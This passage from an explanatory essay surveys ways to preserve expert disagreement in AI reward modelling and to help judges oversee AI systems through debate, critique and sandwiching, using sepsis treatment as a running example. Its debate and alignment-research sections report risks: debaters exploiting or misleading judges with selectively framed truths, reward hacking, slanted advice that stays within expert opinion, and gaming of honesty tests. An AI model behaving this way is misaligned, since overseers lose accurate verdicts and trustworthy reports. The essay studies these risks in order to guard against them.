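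Chua and colleagues see these extra replies as evidence of different but valid outlooks. But the participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted that share at random, the 79% figure would have been about 80%, so it may only show that they accepted replies readily. The method could still suit medicine, for the same reason that NOHARM allows acceptable alternatives.

### Modelling each rater or school

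A developer can also train a model to predict what each rater would say. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system that does this and lets the developer choose a jury. The system predicts the jurors' individual verdicts on a new item and combines them. For a sepsis patient with heart failure, a hospital could give half the jury seats to heart specialists.

In their test, 18 moderators of online communities chose juries to judge whether comments were toxic. These juries changed 14% of the verdicts. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled ratings. The predictions are probably least reliable for unusual advice, because the real jurors may never have rated anything like it.

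*PrefMoE* (2026) describes a reward model with separate parts that specialise in different preferences. With 10 raters, it performed almost the same as a comparable model without separate parts. As the number of raters rose to 100, its performance hardly changed, while the other model got much worse. Hospitals that can recruit only a few specialists may gain little from this design, unless those specialists belong to opposing schools of thought.

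Some developers reduce the influence of strong dissent. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) gives a minority rater's choice less weight the more it conflicts with a general reward model, because a large conflict is more likely to be a mistake. This makes sense when raters are careless, but on an expert panel it could give too little weight to the one doctor who has noticed a complication.

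### Learning the spread of opinion

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, so it can represent an answer that some raters love and others consider dangerous. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons in which some raters had been told to pick the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The training data didn't record which instruction each rater had followed. The researchers then counted how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on questions designed to get harmful replies out of chatbots.

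| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Picked the more helpful reply to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, without caution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, judged by its lowest plausible score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning the spread didn't help by itself. The improvement came from judging each reply by the bottom of its range.

That rule could make a medical system too cautious. Suppose three experts each give a standard treatment 6 out of 10, and give an unusual one 9, 9 and 2. The rule picks the standard treatment even though the unusual one has the higher average. This protects patients if the third expert knows of a real danger. But if that expert just distrusts unfamiliar treatments, the system learns to avoid a better option, and the overseer never finds out it was better because the system never recommends it.

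### Recording each expert's approach

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to describe their clinical approach before they rate anything, and storing each description with that expert's ratings. They haven't tested this, because in their study of psychiatrists they learned about these approaches only from interviews afterwards.

The closest test is in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). A language model read some of a person's past ratings and wrote a short description of their values. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. On four large datasets, the descriptions kept over 70% of the useful information in the past ratings. Facts such as age and ethnicity usually helped much less, except in a survey of political opinions.

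Sorting people into two groups kept 60% of the information for judgements of toxic chatbot replies and 51% for the political survey. It worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements. So a developer may be able to capture much of some disputes by identifying two schools of thought.

These descriptions came from what people did. Experts' own accounts may be less accurate, and others may interpret the same decision differently. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, eight physicians labelled which of four values each option promoted or violated, and pairs of physicians agreed 59% of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether a value was at stake at all.

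### Sending disputed cases to review

A developer can also take disputed cases out of ordinary training and have people examine them, but someone has to find them first. Zhang and colleagues' distributional reward models ranked a strongly disputed pair above an agreed one about 62% of the time in one collection and up to 65% in the other. Standard reward models did slightly worse than guessing. The distributional models are accurate enough to decide which cases to check first, but they would still miss many disputes.

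Zhang and colleagues also used one of these models to find the most divisive 5% of questions in a chatbot test. Of those 50 questions, 21 raised a dispute over whether the chatbot should answer at all, and eight were ambiguous. They didn't examine the other 95% in the same way, so we can't tell how much better this was than picking questions at random.

Review helps less when the dispute is about values. Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussions might only push experts towards conformity, and that agreement might require one of them to give up a defensible approach. In such cases, recording both answers and when each is suitable would be more honest. None of these studies tested whether a system trained this way gives safer advice.

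### When specialists can only say what is wrong

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. For example, a heart specialist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart problem but not know what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial knowledge.

Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, exactly one of which is correct, and each diagnosis has its own specialist. The overseer sends each case to a randomly chosen specialist, who says only whether the diagnosis in their field is correct. Out of 400 cases, about 100 will reach the right specialist, who confirms the diagnosis. In the other 300 or so, the specialist rules out one diagnosis.

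The overseer then checks how often the AI avoided the rejected diagnosis. When the AI is right, it always avoids it. When the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong diagnoses, and there is a one in three chance that the specialist rejected that one. With *K* options, this gives:

estimated accuracy = (*K* − 1) × share of cases in which the AI avoided the rejected option − (*K* − 2)

If the AI avoided the rejected diagnosis in 270 of the 300 cases, or 90%, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. This fits the count, because an AI that is wrong 30% of the time should choose the rejected diagnosis in a third of those cases, or 10% of the total.

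A rejection gives less information than a confirmed diagnosis. At 70% accuracy with four options, the overseer needs about 3.9 rejections to match the precision of one confirmed diagnosis. But rejections are easier to get, and the overseer can combine the two. The 100 confirmed diagnoses alone would give an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Adding the 300 rejections would reduce it to about 3.4.

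Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets. For medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, the usual method put an AI's accuracy at 70.4%, rejections alone put it at 68.8%, and the combination put it at 69.7%. The method was much less reliable on a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, where the usual method gave 19.4% and rejections alone gave 10.8%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points.

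They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI systems. The resulting systems beat several designed by hand. But the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever worked better, which may have overstated the results.

The researchers produced the rejections in these tests from the answer keys, without specialists, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. Suppose the AI's true accuracy is 70%, but 5% of the specialist's rejections rule out the right diagnosis. The AI will then choose the rejected diagnosis in 13% of cases instead of 10%, and its estimated accuracy will fall to 61%.

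Choosing the specialist at random matters too, because if specialists could reject any option they liked, they might pick the most absurd one. An AI that always avoided absurd options would then seem 100% accurate.

The method is therefore poorly suited to questions such as sepsis dosing, where specialists disagree about which answers are wrong. Even the RAND heart panels often differed over which procedures to rule out. If an AI recommended an unusual treatment that was better than the standard one, specialists who wrongly rejected it would lower the AI's score. Several doses may also be acceptable, in which case the method has no single accuracy to estimate for the AI. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when the right answer is unclear. A hospital could still use specialists' rejections to write hazard rules.

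### Whose judgement governs the answer?

If a developer preserves disagreement, someone still has to decide whose judgement governs each answer. In jury learning, whoever chooses the jurors makes that decision. Judging answers by their lowest plausible score gives the most worried raters something close to a veto. Averaging is also a policy choice, according to Jafari and colleagues, because it creates a compromise that no expert holds and nobody deliberately chose.

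One argument for a single consistent policy is that fairness requires giving the same advice to two patients with the same illness and the same wishes. A single policy is also easier to test, and doctors can learn from a trial of it what to expect for the next patient. The policy can be cautious without averaging the experts' judgements. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses to answer if anyone thinks answering is unsafe.

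But a developer's tests may discourage a cautious policy. In the chatbot test that Zhang and colleagues examined, the automated judge always ranked the answer that complied higher when people disagreed about whether to refuse. An overseer who wants a cautious policy should check that the developer's tests don't penalize the system for following it.

The case for several policies is strongest when the right choice depends on what the patient values. A system could follow whichever approach suits the patient, or explain the main options and why doctors disagree. It could also give answers in the same proportions as people's opinions, which *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) attempts for human values. That could be useful for representing public opinion, but it would be a strange way to treat patients, because if 30% of doctors favoured a high dose, the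 system would give it to a random 30% of similar patients.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that AI systems should show users where values conflict, and should change their position for good reasons, not because a user insists. They recognise that someone must still decide which reasons count as good. Showing the disagreement also takes time and gives the user more to do. A patient deciding about blood thinners may want to hear both sides, but a nurse setting up a noradrenaline drip needs one recommended dose quickly.

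It makes sense to have one policy for facts and dangers that experts recognise, and to allow several where the choice should depend on patients' values. For a tool with a known purpose, such as a crisis hotline, Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose approach suits that purpose. This is harder for a general chatbot, where it may be unclear whether a user is curious or in danger. Jafari and colleagues also want developers to disclose which experts' views shaped a system. Without that information, a hospital may mistake another school of medicine's usual practice for an error or a discovery.

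## Helping judges with debate and critique

Whichever experts a developer follows, those experts still have to judge the AI's answers well, which gets harder when the AI knows more than they do. A doctor rating advice on a rare disease may miss a mistake, and the AI then learns that the mistake was acceptable.

One remedy is to have AI systems help the judge. In *critique*, one AI points out possible flaws in another's answer. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs defend opposite answers, and a judge who may not be able to solve the problem alone picks the winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so an AI trained to win debates will do best by defending the truth.

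Suppose an AI recommends an antibiotic dose and a critic objects that it overlooked the patient's failing kidneys. The judge can settle this by checking the blood test, without knowing how to choose the dose. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which AI critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in written summaries.

When experts also disagree with each other, how much a debate helps depends on why they disagree. If one side has misread a test result, a debate can expose the error. It can also narrow a dispute about a whole treatment plan to one question, such as whether the patient's heart can cope with more fluid. But if no trial has compared two doses, the debaters can't supply the missing evidence. And if the choice depends on whether a patient fears a stroke more than a bleed, it is the patient's to make, even if one debater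 wins the argument.

Debate could even work against good advice that is unusual. Recchia and colleagues point out that an AI may recognise the right answer from patterns it can't put into words. Training it to win debates might then teach it to give whichever answer is easier to defend, which in sepsis would often be the usual dose.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debater can also mislead a judge without saying anything false, because the framing of true evidence affects how people interpret it. In the ARISE FLUIDS trial, for example, one debater could say that fluid in the lungs was eight times as common with the more generous fluid strategy, while the other could say that about 95% or more of patients avoided it under either strategy.

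### Human judges with strong opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and answered the judge's questions. In another 448 sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time.

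In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological developments as debate topics, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. In the main debate experiment, each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

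| Topic | Help given to judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Scientific developments | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Scientific developments | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points. Rahman and colleagues report a larger benefit of 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views, but this is the difference between accuracy after debate and accuracy after hearing from a single adviser. About half of that difference arose because the adviser made those judges less accurate. When the adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time.

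The judges also said how confident they were. The researchers measured this with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the judge's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after hearing one adviser.

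The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% in the later study is statistically significant but easy to overrate. The judges began below the 50% that guessing would achieve, and they may have been no better than guessers even after the debate. Their final score works out to 53 correct answers out of 92, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 47% to 67%. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having specialists verify them.

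Combining several people's answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having the judges discuss the debate added nothing.

### Weaker AI models as judges

People can't judge every answer during training, so developers would like weaker, more trusted AI models to judge debates. Carro and colleagues found mixed results. When they gave the models no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the much smaller Gemma 3's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models showed no significant change. The stronger ones probably knew many of the answers already, so debate had less room to help.

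Requiring AI judges to reach consensus cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% in panels made up of copies of one model. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of seven judges drawn from a mix of five models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. An overseer could therefore collect separate verdicts without pushing for consensus, as the RAND/UCLA panels do.

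### Asking the AIs to resolve their own dispute

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tested a less adversarial method. Two AI advisers look for the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and either may change its answer. A weaker AI judge then reads the exchange and decides. The researchers used 620 difficult questions on which exactly one adviser had started with the right answer.

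| Help given to the judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers arguing separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| *For comparison: the better adviser's first answer* | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, but always accepting the better adviser's first answer would have worked slightly better. An overseer would need to know which adviser was better, but might learn this from earlier tests.

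The judge also rarely had to choose between answers, because the advisers reached agreement in about 98% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The researchers call it an "agreement trap" when both advisers settle on a wrong answer. With a stronger judge, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

This is a serious weakness in a contested field. Two AI systems might quickly agree on a sepsis dose because they learned from the same hospitals' records. Their agreement wouldn't settle the dispute among doctors, and a judge who saw only the systems' consensus might never learn about the dispute. The researchers acknowledge that a naturally occurring disagreement may not have a well-defined right answer.

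### Debate as a source of training rewards

When a judge's verdicts are used as rewards in training, approving a wrong answer is especially harmful because the AI learns to repeat it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate makes such verdicts more accurate. One AI answered a programming or logic problem, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker AI then judged the answer right or wrong.

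Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on three of five model pairings, compared with hearing only the first AI defend its own answer. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, as the rate of mistaken approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Debate made no difference on the other two pairings.

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds added almost nothing to the first critique. An overseer with limited time may therefore do better to get one independent critique of each doubtful recommendation than to hold a long debate.

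But the overseer needs to know that the critic is better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues could measure this because software can check code and logic puzzles. Nobody can measure it for a critic of sepsis doses, except on narrow points such as whether it notices a wrong patient weight. The researchers only hypothesize that their results extend to subjects that are harder to check. They also didn't train a model on the verdicts.

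Other researchers have trained models through debate. According to Carro and colleagues, one recent study found that this training reduced reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In another study, debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### When the judge knows the AI is usually right

In both experiments with human judges, the single adviser was wrong about half the time. A hospital wouldn't buy such a system, so its doctors would more likely be judging an AI they knew was usually right, and knowing this can distort their judgement.

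In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". After talking to it, they answered 71% of questions correctly, whereas the AI alone scored 75%. Participants who had first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers did better than the others on questions the AI got wrong, but their overall improvement was not significantly larger.

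A second experiment gave people more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw the AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They became more confident in the AI's answer after the research, even when it was wrong. Paying some of them a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. The researchers attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

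In that experiment, half the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which the AI wrote to help them check its answer. The lists didn't help, and experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be productive. The freelancers were 73–74% accurate in the end. Ten people who researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers were 73% accurate, and the best two of them beat all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to show that working without AI is better, but the result suggests the AI's answer added little to careful research.

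Confirmation bias could be worse where experts disagree, because a reviewer can usually find an expert who supports the AI's advice. A doctor checking an unusually low fluid dose can easily find papers in favour of giving less fluid. An overseer could show a reviewer the competing options without revealing which one the AI chose, and ask for the best evidence against each. Hiding the AI's choice won't work if its dose is so odd that the reviewer can guess which option it is.

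### Every experiment had an answer key

All these experiments scored judges against answers the researchers already had, so they don't show that a method works when nobody knows the answer, or when the answer depends on what a patient values.

The theory behind these methods has a similar gap. It assumes that people's true preferences follow a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI, according to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). If a panel is evenly split on whether to give a patient blood thinners, there may be no single function to compute. The paper adds that an AI's advantage may come less from computing faster than from having learned facts that people haven't. A judge can check a calculation step by step, but can't check a pattern that an AI learned from 100,000 patients that way.

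Researchers often test oversight methods through *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The AI has to be better at the task than non-experts but worse than experts.

1. Non-experts use the AI, with a method such as debate, to answer questions that they couldn't answer well alone.
2. Experts, who take no part in this, check the answers.
3. If the non-experts come close to the experts' standard, the same method might one day help experts supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

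In an encouraging early test in 2022, people who talked to a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people without help. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data for *Confirmation bias*, they found that on factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Those who did well may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy will stop helping once the AI knows everything its users know.

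Sandwiching depends on experts who can mark the answers, so expert disagreement is a problem for it too. Suppose medical students choose sepsis doses with the help of an AI debate, and an intensive care doctor marks them. The students' score will depend on which doctor marks them, because doctors' doses varied widely in the Imperial simulation. If the debate led a student to a better dose than any doctor would give, the doctor would probably mark it wrong.

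An overseer could still run a narrower test by asking the students only whether each dose is dangerous, and including only cases on which several experts had independently agreed. This would show whether debate helps people recognise known dangers, but not whether it helps them recognise an improvement.

### Tests that don't need experts to agree

Events sometimes settle a question that experts could not. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on research completed after the models' training data ends, so that the researchers know the results but the AI cannot have memorised them.

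The same approach would work for clinical trials. Before the results of the VASSPR trial came out, an overseer could have asked doctors how likely early vasopressin was to improve survival, with half of them reading an AI debate first. The trial appears to have found no improvement. A doctor who had said 70% would have a Brier score of 0.49, and one who had said 20% would have a better score of 0.04. The scores would be valid even if the doctors disagreed with each other or with the overseer.

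But a single trial can't show which method of oversight is better, since a doctor may be right by luck. If one method leads to the right answer 60% of the time and another 70%, an overseer would need about 350 settled questions for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Judging the same questions with both methods could reduce this number, but large trials in any one field are rare. Trials also measure average results, and predicting those may require different skills from choosing the next dose for one patient.

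Another approach is to plant errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team instruct an AI to hide mistakes in a collection of research papers while another team, helped by AI, tries to find them. *FindTheFlaws* provides five collections of worked answers in which experts have checked the reasoning and marked specific errors. In that paper, Recchia and colleagues note that most studies of oversight check only whether a judge rejected a bad answer, so a judge who rejected it for a mistaken reason is still counted as correct.

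An overseer could insert a false kidney result into an AI's argument for a drug dose and see whether a debate helps the judge find it. Doctors who disagree about the dose can still agree that the result is false. Like consistency checks on an AI's answers, this method finds some errors without anyone needing to know the best treatment.

### Advice on AI alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. Developers increasingly want AI systems to do this research, so people will have to judge an AI's advice about which experiments to run and what the results mean. Specialists often disagree about what counts as progress.

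In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how to get AI systems to do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He notes that people disagree about which existing research is good, and asks who decides what the best experts' standard is.

Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, which people can mostly evaluate only by thinking about it, as in philosophy. Other research is easier to test. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on a test, and some resembles ordinary science, where researchers can test a hypothesis or check the mathematics. He proposes automating the more testable work first and using it to find better ways of judging the rest.

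He doubts that debate can always close the gap. He suggests that a large team of untrained online workers would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, even if AIs debated it for them. But he thinks work at the level of top human experts should be substantially easier to judge than work far beyond it.

A reader on the forum LessWrong, replying to *can we safely automate alignment research*, argued that alignment research may be inherently harder to automate than research into making AI more capable, because measures such as revenue can ultimately show whether AI has become more capable, while alignment depends on "potentially faulty human judgement". The argument seems too strong for Carlsmith's testable kinds of research, since an experiment can show that a safety method fails. It is more convincing for the final decision on whether a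 new system is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why that decision is so hard to check. Medical trials eventually exposed the harm from starch solutions, but researchers can't safely put a powerful AI where it could cause a catastrophe and wait to see what it does. They have to test it in safer settings and judge how far the results apply to dangerous ones. A debate could break this judgement into smaller questions, though experts may still disagree about how relevant a particular experiment is.

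Someone also has to combine the answers. Ten studies that each suggest a system is safe may all mislead if they depend on the same false assumption, just as judges can all make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate methods have no good way of combining evidence that is connected in this way.

Research also involves many small choices, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that several options may be plausible for each. It gives the example of an unstated rule against calculating hundreds of results for different subgroups and then analysing only the most surprising one. A critic who could see all the calculations could expose a breach of this rule. It would be harder to object to an AI that repeatedly chose the more reassuring of two reasonable tests. If its advice were slanted but stayed within the range of expert opinion, the slant would show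 only in the pattern over many cases.

Specialists who can't agree on a research plan may still agree on whether a prediction came true. An overseer could ask the AI and the specialists to predict the results of planned experiments, and give more weight to those with more accurate records. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that an AI could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests very well even if those tests don't reliably measure honesty.
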